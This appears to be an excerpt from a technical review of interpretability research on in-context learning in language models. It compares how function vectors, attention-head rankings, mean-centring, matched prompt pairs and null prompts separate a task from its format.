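   with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts.

An attention head's output is always a weighted sum, but the weights normally change with the prompt, so a good fit with fixed weights is informative. In Gemma 2-2B, the average cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual vectors was at least 0.925. The reconstructed vectors also worked when Wang and colleagues added them to zero-shot prompts. In a small check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two models, the reconstructed vectors achieved 82 to 112 percent of the full vector's accuracy.

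As a control, Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct each vector from the contributions of other prompts. The cosine similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85, so most of the vector is common to all prompts for the task, which supports using a mean. However, the control prompts came from the same task and used the same template, so the common part could be t, f or a mixture. Trying to reconstruct a country-capital vector from antonym demonstrations would show how much of the similarity is unrelated to capitals.

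The choice of heads may also make prompts look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues selected heads by their AIE, which depends on inserting a task-conditioned mean. If a head conveys the task differently in each prompt, its contributions cancel out in the mean, so the head scores low and is left out of v(p).

The mean hides most when some demonstrations are more useful than others. In a past-tense task, "make: made" shows the rule, whereas "let: let" could equally be an example of copying. Wang and colleagues built prompts with five demonstrations, of which only the second and fourth were clear. The fitted weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01, so the two clear demonstrations had about 77 percent of the total. (The table of weights gives identical values for two different tasks under different conditions, which looks like a copying error, but not in this row.)

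This selection depends partly on the demonstrations exchanging information. Wang and colleagues tested prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear. Of the attention the selected heads gave to demonstrations, 61 percent went to the clear ones in the intact model, compared with 32 percent when the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations. If the clear demonstrations were in different positions in each prompt, an average by position would show little of this selection. A task-conditioned mean also averages across positions, which leaves a single vector.

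Averaging over queries can also hide the query's influence. Wang and colleagues corrupted either the demonstrations or the query, then recomputed where the last token attends. On country-capital prompts, corrupting the query more reliably reduced both attention to the demonstrations and the accuracy of the resulting vector. At least for this task, then, the query affects how the heads collect task information, so t and q are not cleanly separate.

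### Subtracting a general mean

Part of what prompts have in common has nothing to do with any task. A model's activations are usually not spread evenly around zero but share a large offset in one direction, whatever the text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe an activation as a behavior of interest, plus this offset, plus noise. Averaging removes the noise and keeps the offset. Mean-centring removes the offset as well, by subtracting an average over ordinary training text:

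centred vector = mean over prompts for the task − mean over general text

Average activations from GPT-2 XL for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories illustrate the problem. In a late layer, all three averages most strongly promoted the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph".

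Centring matters when an experimenter adds a mean activation to a state that already contains the offset, because the result then includes the offset twice. Jorgensen and colleagues tested centring on Todd and colleagues' layer average of the residual stream. At layer 15 of GPT-J, it raised zero-shot accuracy across the six usual tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 percent.

Postmus and Abreu (2024) repeated the comparison on GPT-J in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, using the best layer and strength for each method. They also tested a conceptor, a matrix calculated from how the task's activations vary. The conceptor multiplies the model's state instead of being added to it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

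| Task | Layer average | Centred layer average | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Capitalisation | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Country-capital | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 |
| English-French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 |
| Past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

The centred average does better on every task and about twice as well on capitals. The conceptor does better still, possibly because a single average discards information about how activations vary. But it also changes the state in a different way, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

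Todd and colleagues found that the function vector beat the layer average by 48 points on zero-shot prompts. Moving the average to layer 15 and centring it reduces that gap to about 12 points, so much of the apparent advantage of selecting heads came from the choice of layer and the shared offset. The figures come from separate papers, though, and the function vector might also improve with a better layer or with centring. Centring would probably help it less than it helps the average, because attention outputs have a smaller offset than the residual stream, at least in GPT-2 models.

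Jorgensen and colleagues report that centring helped at only some layers, and that the size of a layer's offset did not predict the benefit. The offset was much smaller in Llama 2 than in GPT-J, so the gains may not carry over.

Centring on general text does not remove the template's contribution, because ordinary web pages rarely consist of ten lines of "Q:" and "A:". To remove f, an experimenter would have to subtract a mean over other tasks in the same template, which would also remove whatever the tasks have in common. If the only other task were synonyms, subtracting its mean from the antonym mean would remove the instruction to answer with a single related word, which the antonym task also requires.

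## Which prompt pairs separate the task from the format?

Shuffling the labels, replacing the instruction and dropping the demonstrations each change several things about a prompt at once. A matched pair instead consists of two informative prompts that the model can answer and that differ in a single factor, such as the rule. When an experimenter patches a head from one prompt into the other, any effect must come from that factor or from something that changes along with it.

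Ordinary tasks rarely allow such a pair. The prompts "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, France →" and "Italy → Italian, Japan → Japanese, France →" share their template, inputs and query but differ in the rule. However, the example outputs and the correct answer also change from cities to languages. A head that registers only that the outputs are cities could therefore respond to this contrast as strongly as a head that carries the country-to-capital relation.

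### Changing the rule or the answer

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using arbitrary words. In its main task, which Wessel later adopted, the third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Any word can fill any position, so the rule and the words can vary independently. Llama-3.1 70B completes 95 percent of these patterns correctly after two demonstrations.

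They built two contrasts, shown here with ordinary words in place of their random tokens.

| Contrast | Recipient | Donor | Recipient's answer | Donor's answer | Answer if the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rule, keep the answer | cup tree cup, lamp road lamp, fish coin … | tree cup cup, road lamp lamp, coin fish … | fish | fish | coin |
| Keep the rule, change the answer | cup tree cup, lamp road lamp, fish coin … | cup tree cup, lamp road lamp, coin fish … | fish | coin | coin |

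In the rule contrast, "fish" is the correct answer to both prompts, so a head that holds the finished answer has the same content in both, and patching it doesn't change the output. Patching a head that carries the rule "repeat the second word" makes the model output the recipient's own second word, "coin". That answer is wrong in both prompts, so it can't have been copied from the donor's finished answer.

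The answer contrast instead uses two prompts that both follow ABA but have different answers. Transplanting the rule therefore has no effect, while transplanting the donor's answer changes the output from "fish" to "coin".

Yang and colleagues scored each patch by how far it moves the model's logits towards the expected new answer:

s = [z′(coin) − z′(fish)] − [z(coin) − z(fish)]

where z is a logit before the patch and z′ the same logit afterwards. Suppose "fish" starts at 14 and "coin" at 9, and the patch changes them to 12 and 11. The score is (11 − 12) − (9 − 14) = 4. The model would still answer "fish", so a high score for one head does not mean that the head can change the answer alone.

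Because the first two words are swapped, a head that copies the first word of the query whatever the rule outputs "fish" in the recipient and "coin" in the donor, so it scores well on both contrasts. Yang and colleagues also ran each contrast with ABB as the recipient's rule and averaged the two scores. In the ABB version, the same head pushes towards the wrong word and gets a negative score, so its average is near zero.

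| What the head's output carries | Rule contrast | Answer contrast |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | positive | zero |
| The correct answer | zero | positive |
| The first word of the query | about zero after averaging | about zero after averaging |
| The template, or that the third word is a repeat | zero | zero |

Patching at different positions then separated three groups of heads. The rule contrast had an effect in early layers at the last word of each demonstration, which is the same in both prompts, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The early-layer effect identified the abstraction heads and the middle-layer effect the induction heads, both of which appeared in Wessel's experiments. The answer contrast had its effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt, and identified the retrieval heads.

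Yang and colleagues checked these labels against attention patterns, which they had not used to select the heads. Abstraction heads attend from the third word of a demonstration to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. Induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each demonstration, and retrieval heads attend to the query word that the rule requires. They also compared the heads' outputs across four prompts that use the same words in different roles. The outputs of abstraction and induction heads were similar when a word played the same role, while those of retrieval heads were similar when the word was the same. The agreement between these methods is better evidence for the labels than the patching scores alone.

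In smaller models, the two contrasts pick out mostly different heads. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel applied both contrasts at the end of prompts with ten demonstrations. The five highest-scoring heads on each contrast do not overlap in Gemma 2-2B or Llama 3.1-8B, and only one head is in both groups in Qwen 3-4B. In Gemma, the top rule heads are in layers 12 to 17 and the top answer heads in layers 18 to 25.

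Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in 13 models on three tasks, though the results for GPT-2 were less clear. But a model could also solve such a task in another way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), networks trained from scratch on a similar task with few words and few rules first solved it using simple word statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. Correct answers on the task are therefore weak evidence for the three-stage circuit, and the main evidence has to come from the patching results.

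### Heads that serve both rules

As the last row of the table above shows, matched pairs miss heads whose output is the same in both prompts. Such a head might detect that the third word always repeats an earlier one, or track where each demonstration begins. It scores zero, even though the model may depend on this information under both ABA and ABB.

Wessel acknowledges this limit and suggests it explains why transplanting all three groups of heads into a prompt with one demonstration did not raise Gemma's accuracy to the level it reached with ten. Heads that serve both rules may well account for part of the gap, but so may heads that fell below the significance threshold and the feed-forward networks, which Wessel did not patch.

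To find a head that detects repetition, an experimenter would need a prompt that breaks both rules, such as "cup tree lamp, road bird salt". This is a null prompt, so experimenters need null prompts as well as matched pairs.

Matched pairs also require a model that can do both tasks. Yang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model gave each correct answer a probability of at least 0.9. Wessel required only that the model rank the correct answer first, because Gemma and Qwen rarely reached 0.9 with fewer than four demonstrations. Even this looser test sometimes left too few pairs. In a letter task, "a b c" becomes "a b d" under one rule and "b c d" becomes "a c d" under the other. For one condition of this task, Gemma had no valid pairs with one demonstration and only four pairs with two demonstrations.

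Despite these differences in design, the rule contrast seems to find many of the same heads as Todd and colleagues' procedure. Wessel cites Yang and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 between induction heads and heads that produce function vectors. However, that figure comes from a task with two rules and arbitrary words, where a format or output set can contribute little.

### Changing the format and keeping the task

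An experimenter can also keep the task and change the format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson did this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect. They used three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and English multiple-choice questions with four lettered options. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each format, 1,050 in total, and ran them through two Llama and two Qwen models.

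They ranked the heads in two ways. The causal ranking follows Todd and colleagues, except that its null prompts keep the outputs and replace the inputs ("House → Cold" for "Hot → Cold"). They averaged each head's indirect effect over all three formats to get its average indirect effect (AIE). The donor and recipient prompts normally share a format, so a head that carries only the format should score near zero. As with shuffled labels, though, a high-scoring head may carry the format along with the task.

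The other ranking involves no patching. For each head, Opiełka and colleagues took these steps.

1. They recorded the head's output at the last token of every prompt.

2. They computed the cosine similarity between the outputs for each pair of prompts.

3. They made a second list for the same pairs, with a 1 if the two prompts share a relation and a 0 if they do not, regardless of format.

4. They calculated the rank correlation between the two lists.

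A head gets a high score if its output for English antonyms is more similar to its output for French and multiple-choice antonyms than to its output for other relations. The two rankings shared few heads.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

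The two rankings still overlap more than chance would predict. Their top 100s share 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share about ten (100²/1,024). But most heads have an AIE near zero, so the lower part of the causal top 100 contains many heads with hardly any effect. The absence of shared heads at the very top, where the causal effects are largest, matters more because it means that the heads that best restore the answer are not the ones whose outputs are most alike across formats.

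### Are function vectors free of format?

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within one prompt format, their average cosine similarity is 0.90, even across different relations. A multiple-choice antonym vector is therefore much more like a multiple-choice synonym vector than like an open-ended antonym vector.

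This shows that format dominates the vectors, but they could still share a part that encodes the task. Suppose a vector has four numbers, one each for "antonym", "synonym", "open-ended" and "multiple choice", and the format numbers are five times as large as the task numbers.

| Vector | Value |
|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | (1, 0, 5, 0) |
| Antonym, multiple choice | (1, 0, 0, 5) |
| Synonym, multiple choice | (0, 1, 0, 5) |

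The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of only 1/26, or 0.04, even though their antonym part is the same in both formats. The two multiple-choice vectors have a similarity of 25/26, or 0.96. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared task representation should show up in the cosine similarity, but a large format part can hide it. Subtracting each format's average over all relations before comparing the vectors would be a fairer test.

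Patching across formats suggests that the formats have some part in common. Opiełka and colleagues took mean outputs from informative prompts in one format and inserted them into null prompts in another, using Llama 3.1 70B.

| Donor format | Recipient format | Highest AIE of any head | Heads in common with the original causal top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
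| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

A head's output from multiple-choice prompts can help the model produce a word in an open-ended prompt, but its output from open-ended prompts hardly helps the model produce a letter in a multiple-choice prompt. One possible reason is that multiple-choice prompts require a step that open-ended prompts don't, from the right word to its letter. The effects in the bottom two rows are close to zero, so their ranking provides little evidence about which heads matter. In all six combinations, none of the five heads with the most format-independent outputs ranked in the top five by causal effect.

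The format part also affects what the vectors do. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with prompts that demonstrate antonyms and then translation into French. Without intervention, the model continues with the later task. For the query "salty", it gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49 percent and the antonym "sweet" 2 percent. They then added antonym vectors from each format, using either the ordinary function vector or what they call a concept vector, which sums the outputs of the heads whose activity is most similar across formats.

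| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The French function vector promotes French antonyms, and the multiple-choice vector promotes a punctuation mark. This result comes from one query at the most effective layer, but averages over many prompts also show that function vectors work best when the two formats match. Vectors from Spanish prompts favored the French translation almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, which suggests that the vectors carry something like "use the foreign language" rather than a particular language.

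Concept vectors are more consistent across formats than function vectors, but they have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, while function vectors can introduce one. Similarity across formats alone is therefore the wrong criterion for finding the heads that cause in-context learning.

Multiple choice is also a large change of format. The model has to compare the options and answer with a letter, so part of the apparent effect of format may come from these extra steps. Opiełka and colleagues addressed this by listing the options without letters and having the model answer with the word itself. The function vectors still clustered by format, so the letters don't fully explain the clustering. But the model still had to choose from a list, which is a different operation from producing a word without options.

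These results also limit how far we can generalize Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors work in other templates and in ordinary sentences. The model always had to produce a word in those tests, so the vectors' transfer between such prompts is not enough to call them independent of format.

### Inferring an answer and naming it

Replacing only the label words is a much smaller change. Tao and colleagues used it to test whether a model infers the answer before choosing a label. In their main task, the model determines whether one sentence follows from another. The donor's demonstrations use the labels "true" and "false", and the recipient's use "cat" and "dog" with the same meanings.

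The two prompts also have different queries, chosen so that the right answers differ. Suppose the donor's answer is "true" and the recipient's is "dog", which here means "false". The experimenter replaces the whole residual stream at the recipient's last token with the donor's, after one layer at a time. There are three likely results:

- "dog": the donor has not worked out its answer by this layer, so the recipient's own query still decides.
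- "cat": the donor has inferred "true" but not yet turned it into a word, and the recipient's later layers express it with the recipient's labels.
- "true": the donor has already chosen the word.

The informative result is an answer that neither prompt gives by itself, as in Yang and colleagues' rule contrast. In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, replacing the state after layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer at "dog". Replacing it after layers 18 to 20 gave "cat" in at least 70 percent of cases for nearly all the label sets, which included "foo" and "bar". After later layers, "true" gradually displaced "cat".

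Tao and colleagues used a baseline in which both prompts have the labels "true" and "false". If the results for "cat" and "dog" match this baseline, the model is probably doing the same thing whatever the labels are. Any difference must involve the label words. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 70 billion parameters and on sentiment and news-topic tasks.

This is fairly strong evidence that at some stage the answer does not yet depend on the label words, at least when the model does the task well, since Tao and colleagues generally analyzed only settings with accuracy above 70 percent. The method replaces everything at the last token, so it can show which layers perform the two steps but not which heads. Repeating it one head at a time would help interpret the shuffled-label ranking, in which a head that infers the answer and a head that names it may both score well.

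### Hiding the template or the content

"Format" can also mean the tokens of the template, such as "Article:" and "Answer:", as opposed to the words of the demonstrations. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided the demonstrations into template tokens, stopwords (including punctuation), content words and labels, and removed each kind in turn.

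The main experiment leaves the text unchanged. The model processes the whole prompt, but the query can attend only to certain kinds of token in the demonstrations. The labels and the instruction are always visible. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the 33-billion-parameter Llama with four demonstrations.

| Visible to the query | News topics | Sentiment | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
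| No demonstrations | 70.2 | 88.6 | 30.2 |
| Labels and content words | 24.4 | 61.7 | 10.5 |
| Labels and stopwords | 72.9 | 92.7 | 69.1 |
| Labels and template tokens | 80.5 | 95.2 | 75.2 |
| Everything except content words | 82.3 | 95.4 | 76.1 |
| Everything | 85.0 | 96.5 | 78.4 |

Hiding the content words lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, whereas showing them without the template gives worse results than no demonstrations. Bai and colleagues also report an average drop of about 33 points for this model when they hide only the template tokens. That figure is less reliable because the accuracies behind it are almost identical to those for content words alone, even though the stopwords should have been visible too. In Gemma 3 4B, where the two conditions give different results, accuracy with only the template hidden was still between 77 and 91 percent.

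The content words still affect accuracy, but indirectly, through information that the template tokens take from them and pass on to the query. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues deleted the content words from the text, so that the template tokens could not attend to them either. Average accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 percentage points lower than when the words were only hidden from the query. In the 33-billion-parameter model, it was 70.4 percent instead of 80.1.

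An activation at a template token therefore reflects content as well as format. A patch at the "Answer:" of a demonstration can transfer much of the information from the article before it, and a null prompt with the same template but different content will have different activations at the template tokens.

When Bai and colleagues deleted the template tokens throughout the prompt, including around the query, accuracy fell to zero in every model. It returned to its usual level when they put back just the last token of the prompt, so the deletion had probably removed the model's cue to give a label. In a milder test, replacing the template's words with random strings, the same ones in every demonstration, lowered average accuracy from 81.6 to 68.2 percent in the 33-billion-parameter model and from 74.8 to 15.5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Changing the template to control for format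 may therefore also change how well the model does the task.

### The same text with and without speaker roles

In a chat format, special markers show which parts of a prompt come from the user and which from the assistant. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether these roles have an effect separate from that of the words. They studied how often a hint such as "I think the answer is B" makes a model choose a wrong option.

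Their model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained as an assistant. Before each multiple-choice question, they placed eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant, none containing a hint. The control put the same eight exchanges in a single user message, written as "Q:" and "A:" pairs with no role markers between them. The question was always in chat format. They fixed the 383 test items before running any model.

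| Before the question | Correct without a hint | Rise in the hinted answer's probability | Switches to the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 6 points | 0% of 11 items |
| Eight exchanges with roles | 25% | 14 points | 46% of 97 items |
| The same text without roles | 14% | 4 points | 0% of 53 items |

The last column covers only items that the model answers correctly without a hint, and these items differ between conditions. On the 41 items that it answers correctly after both versions of the text, hints changed 19 answers when the text had roles and none when it did not. Gupta and colleagues point out that they did not plan this comparison, and the 41 items come from only 11 questions. In Gemma-2-2b, hints changed 7 of 42 answers with roles and none without roles.

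The dialogue's words alone therefore do not explain its effect. The roles seem to activate heads that the model already has. In a separate set of items, resetting six heads to their outputs on prompts without a hint reversed 53 percent of the switches the dialogue had caused, compared with an average of 2 percent for random heads.

What the roles contribute is less clear. They also raise accuracy without a hint from 3 to 25 percent, so they may mainly help the model answer questions in a chat format at all. Gupta and colleagues tried to isolate the markers with dialogues in which the user states a wrong fact, but the model hardly ever gave either the correct or the hinted answer, so the test was uninformative. The base model also follows hints without roles, since a hint in a plain-text question raised the probability of the wrong answer by 31 points. The exchanges with roles may work simply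 because their format matches the question's. Placing both versions of the text before plain-text questions would test this explanation, which predicts a larger effect from the version without roles.

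## Does the null prompt change which heads are found?

When tasks are given as written instructions, the choice of null prompt seems to have little effect on which heads are found. Davidson and colleagues ranked each model's heads against three kinds of null text (sampled tokens, encyclopedia text and instructions for other tasks), with both short and longer instructions. They report "minimal deviation" in the top 20 heads across these six conditions.

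Comparing the three kinds of null text is a fairly clean test. The null text is not used to compute the task-conditioned means, so for a given instruction length the inserted activations should be the same and only the prompt that receives them changes. Changing the instruction length is a less clean test because it also changes the informative prompts.

The agreement is incomplete. Davidson and colleagues say in their discussion that one kind of null text is "unlike the other two". They apparently mean the instructions for other tasks, since they then explain that these still convey that there is a task. They show the selected heads as maps of four Llama models and describe the agreement in words, so the exact size of the difference is hard to judge.

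The small deviation suggests that most of the top 20 heads carry information about the particular task. Heads that indicate only the presence of a task should drop out of the top 20 when the null text is itself an instruction.

But the scores are averages over about 50 tasks, so a null text that matters a lot for two or three of them would barely change the ranking. The three kinds of null text are also similar. None of them shows the model ten outputs of the right kind, whereas a shuffled-label prompt does, so the result is little evidence about how the choice of null prompt affects demonstrations.

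### Demonstrations and instructions lead to different heads

Davidson and colleagues also ranked the heads with the original procedure, using demonstrations and shuffled labels. The top 20 heads found with demonstrations and the top 20 found with instructions have few in common.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared heads in the two top 20s | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base and instruction-tuned | 28 × 24 = 672 | 7 | 20 × 20/672 = 0.60 |
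| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 4 | 20 × 20/1,024 = 0.39 |

The last column assumes that one list is drawn at random, so each of the 20 heads in the other list has a 20/672 or 20/1,024 chance of being in it. Even four shared heads would occur less than once in a thousand such draws. This assumption slightly understates the overlap expected by chance, because important heads tend to be in the middle of the network. If both lists were drawn from the same third of the layers, they would share an average of 1.8 and 1.2 heads by chance. The observed overlap is still well above that, but 13 to 16 of the 20 heads differ.

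Heads from one list also have some effect in the other setting. The next table gives the average causal indirect effect (CIE) of each set of 20 heads, in percentage points of probability.

| Model | Demonstration heads, tested on demonstrations | Instruction heads, tested on demonstrations | Instruction heads, tested on instructions | Demonstration heads, tested on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
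| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

The median head in these models scores about 0.001 points or less, so even the lowest number in the table is far above a typical head's score. The four or seven heads in both sets account for some of this gap.

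Davidson and colleagues report that instruction heads help more with demonstrations (0.29 to 0.41 points) than demonstration heads help with instructions (0.10 to 0.27 points). They take this as evidence that models follow instructions partly with heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, and that the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

However, the best heads for demonstrations score 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as the best heads for instructions, so the two settings have different scales. The asymmetry reverses when scores are measured relative to the best heads in each setting. Instruction heads reach 16 to 25 percent of the top score on demonstrations, while demonstration heads reach 28 to 50 percent of the top score on instructions. The raw comparison is therefore weak evidence for the asymmetry.

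A separate test supports their interpretation better. They built function vectors by combining the heads found in one setting with the mean activations from the other. Instruction heads with demonstration activations usually lost less accuracy than demonstration heads with instruction activations, except on shuffled prompts in the base models. Control vectors built from the heads with scores closest to zero did no better than adding no vector.

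### Why the overlap alone cannot settle the question

Davidson and colleagues insert mean activations from demonstrations into shuffled demonstrations, and mean activations from instructions into null instructions. The informative prompt and the null prompt therefore change together. A low overlap between the heads found in the two cases could come from either change, so it does not by itself show that models use mostly different heads for demonstrations and instructions.

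Suppose a head conveys only that the answer should be a capital city, and the model uses it with both kinds of prompt. The head is likely to score near zero against a shuffled-label prompt, which already lists ten capitals. The null prompt "Critic Grace Dent has" doesn't suggest a capital, so inserting the head's mean activation there may help a lot. The head would then appear only on the instruction list because the null prompts differ, even though the model uses it in both cases.

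The agreement between the three null instructions does not rule this out, because none of them lists any capitals. A better test would insert both sets of means into the same recipient, such as a zero-shot prompt. If the overlap then rose from 4 heads to, say, 12, most of the original difference would have come from the null prompts. If it stayed at 4, the informative prompts would be the more likely cause.

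In most of the models, adding both function vectors raised accuracy more than adding either one, which is some further evidence that the two kinds of prompt convey different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues do not determine how much each factor contributes.

### What Zhang and Nanda changed

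Work on a different task shows that the choice of corrupted prompt can change the selected heads substantially. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They corrupted either the second "John" or the two names in the first clause. In each case they replaced the names or added random noise to the vectors that represent them.

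Each head's effect was averaged over 500 prompts, and a head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. The heads reported here are those that helped, as measured by the difference between the logits of the two names. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Corrupted words | Names replaced | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 |
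| "John" and "Mary" in the first clause | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

On this measure, corrupting different words changes nearly all the heads found, but switching between replacement and noise makes little difference. Only head 9.9 is in all four lists.

The difference makes sense. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps both names in the sentence but changes which one occurs twice, so patching mostly finds heads that help track the repetition. Replacing the names in the first clause removes "Mary", so patching finds the heads that copy the name to the output. The model needs both groups, but each corruption reveals mostly one.

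Null prompts for in-context learning differ in a similar way, because a shuffled-label prompt keeps the outputs while a null instruction or a zero-shot prompt removes them. By analogy, one would expect the ranking to change more between these two types than among the three null instructions. This is only an analogy, because the name task has no demonstrations.

Noise and replacement do give clearly different results on another task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda tried both replacing "45" with "01" and adding noise to it, and they call the resulting sets of heads "mostly disjoint". The amount of overlap depends on the measure. By logit difference, each method finds five helpful heads, and three are the same. By probability, replacement finds three heads and noise finds seven, with two in common.

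They suspect that noise damages the model's processing as well as removing information. In normal sentences, the heads that copy names give the right name 58 percent of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they give 26 percent to "Mary" and 21 percent to the first "John". Restoring the heads that normally guide this attention brought the logit difference fully back to normal after a replacement, but only about halfway after noise.

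Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens, and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists. They also advise trying several choices of which words to corrupt. For instructions, the first recommendation favors coherent null texts over sampled tokens. But sampled tokens are still real tokens, and the small deviation Davidson and colleagues found suggests they are less disruptive than noise, at least for ranking heads.

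### Selecting heads without a null prompt

A gradient-based ranking avoids null prompts. Pham and colleagues marked by hand the words that an instruction needs to define its task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". They ran the model on the informative prompt and used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace its score for the correct answer back through the network. This method assigns a share of the score to each attention weight. A head's rank depends on the total positive share of its weights on the marked words.

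This method and the average indirect effect (AIE) select mostly different heads. Pham and colleagues measured the AIE against null prompts made of sampled tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that both methods select are all in the middle layers.

But this difference does not show that the null prompt matters, because the scoring rule also changes. The gradient-based score favors heads that read directly from the marked words, while the AIE favors heads whose output raises the probability of the answer. Suppose an early head copies the information from "country" to the "A:" before the answer, and a later head reads it there. The later head could have a high AIE and a low gradient-based score regardless of the null prompt.

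The gradient-based heads gave better function vectors than the heads chosen by average indirect effect (AIE) only when all tasks shared one set of heads. This suggests that averaging over tasks weakened the AIE list. The shared AIE heads failed on tasks that involve capitalisation or translation, while the gradient-based heads worked to some extent. The gradient-based method is also much faster, processing about 1,340 prompts per minute compared with three for the AIE.

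In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) use ordinary text instead of a null prompt. They average a head's attention over a large body of text, predict the head's output from that average, and measure how far its actual output on the task differs from the prediction. Function vectors built from the heads with the largest differences were about as accurate as those built from heads chosen by average indirect effect (AIE). Heads that are useful for building function vectors can therefore be found without a null prompt.

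### How much of the difference is noise?

Two rankings of heads can differ even with the same kind of null prompt. Adler and colleagues reran Todd and colleagues' procedure on all 448 heads of GPT-J. For antonyms, capitals and past tenses, they recovered 7, 8 and 7 of the original ten heads. So if changing the kind of null prompt also left seven of the ten heads the same, that would be little evidence that the null prompt matters.

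The rerun differed from the original in that Adler and colleagues ranked the heads for one task at a time, while Todd and colleagues averaged over many tasks. When Adler and colleagues applied their own method to three different splits of the data in Gemma-2-2B, the resulting lists of ten heads had 7 to 10 heads in common.

One source of noise is the number of prompts. If the CIE of a head varies between prompts with a standard deviation σ, and an experimenter uses n prompts for each of T tasks, the standard error of the AIE for those tasks is roughly

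SE = σ / √(n × T)

Suppose σ is 5 percentage points, an invented but plausible value. With 25 prompts for each of 50 tasks, the standard error is 5/√1,250, or 0.14 points. This is half the average score of the top instruction heads in Llama-3.1-8B (0.28 points) but a tenth of the average for its demonstration heads (1.36 points). The instruction ranking would be much noisier, which could lower its overlap with the demonstration ranking. Davidson and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over the six conditions, but not when they compare the conditions with each other.

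Using more prompts would lower the standard error. Yin and Steinhardt used 100 for each of 37 tasks, which gives a standard error of 0.08 points under the same assumption. Davidson and colleagues ran each condition with only one random seed. Repeating one condition with new prompts would show how much the top 20 heads change when the kind of null text stays the same.

Two studies can also select different heads because they use different tasks, and extra prompts do not remove this difference. A head that helps only with translation scores zero in a collection without translation, even if both studies measure every effect perfectly.

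A fixed cut-off makes small differences look larger. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, most AIE scores are close to zero and a few are much higher. The first few places in such a ranking are fairly stable, but many heads have similar scores near the cut-off. If the heads in places 19 to 22 score 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 points, and the standard error is 0.14, their order is largely due to chance. The rerun on GPT-J fits this pattern. For antonyms, it reproduced the original top five exactly, but three of the other five heads changed.

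The number of heads selected is also largely a convention. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) uses 20 heads for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses 100 for the same model, although both follow Todd and colleagues.

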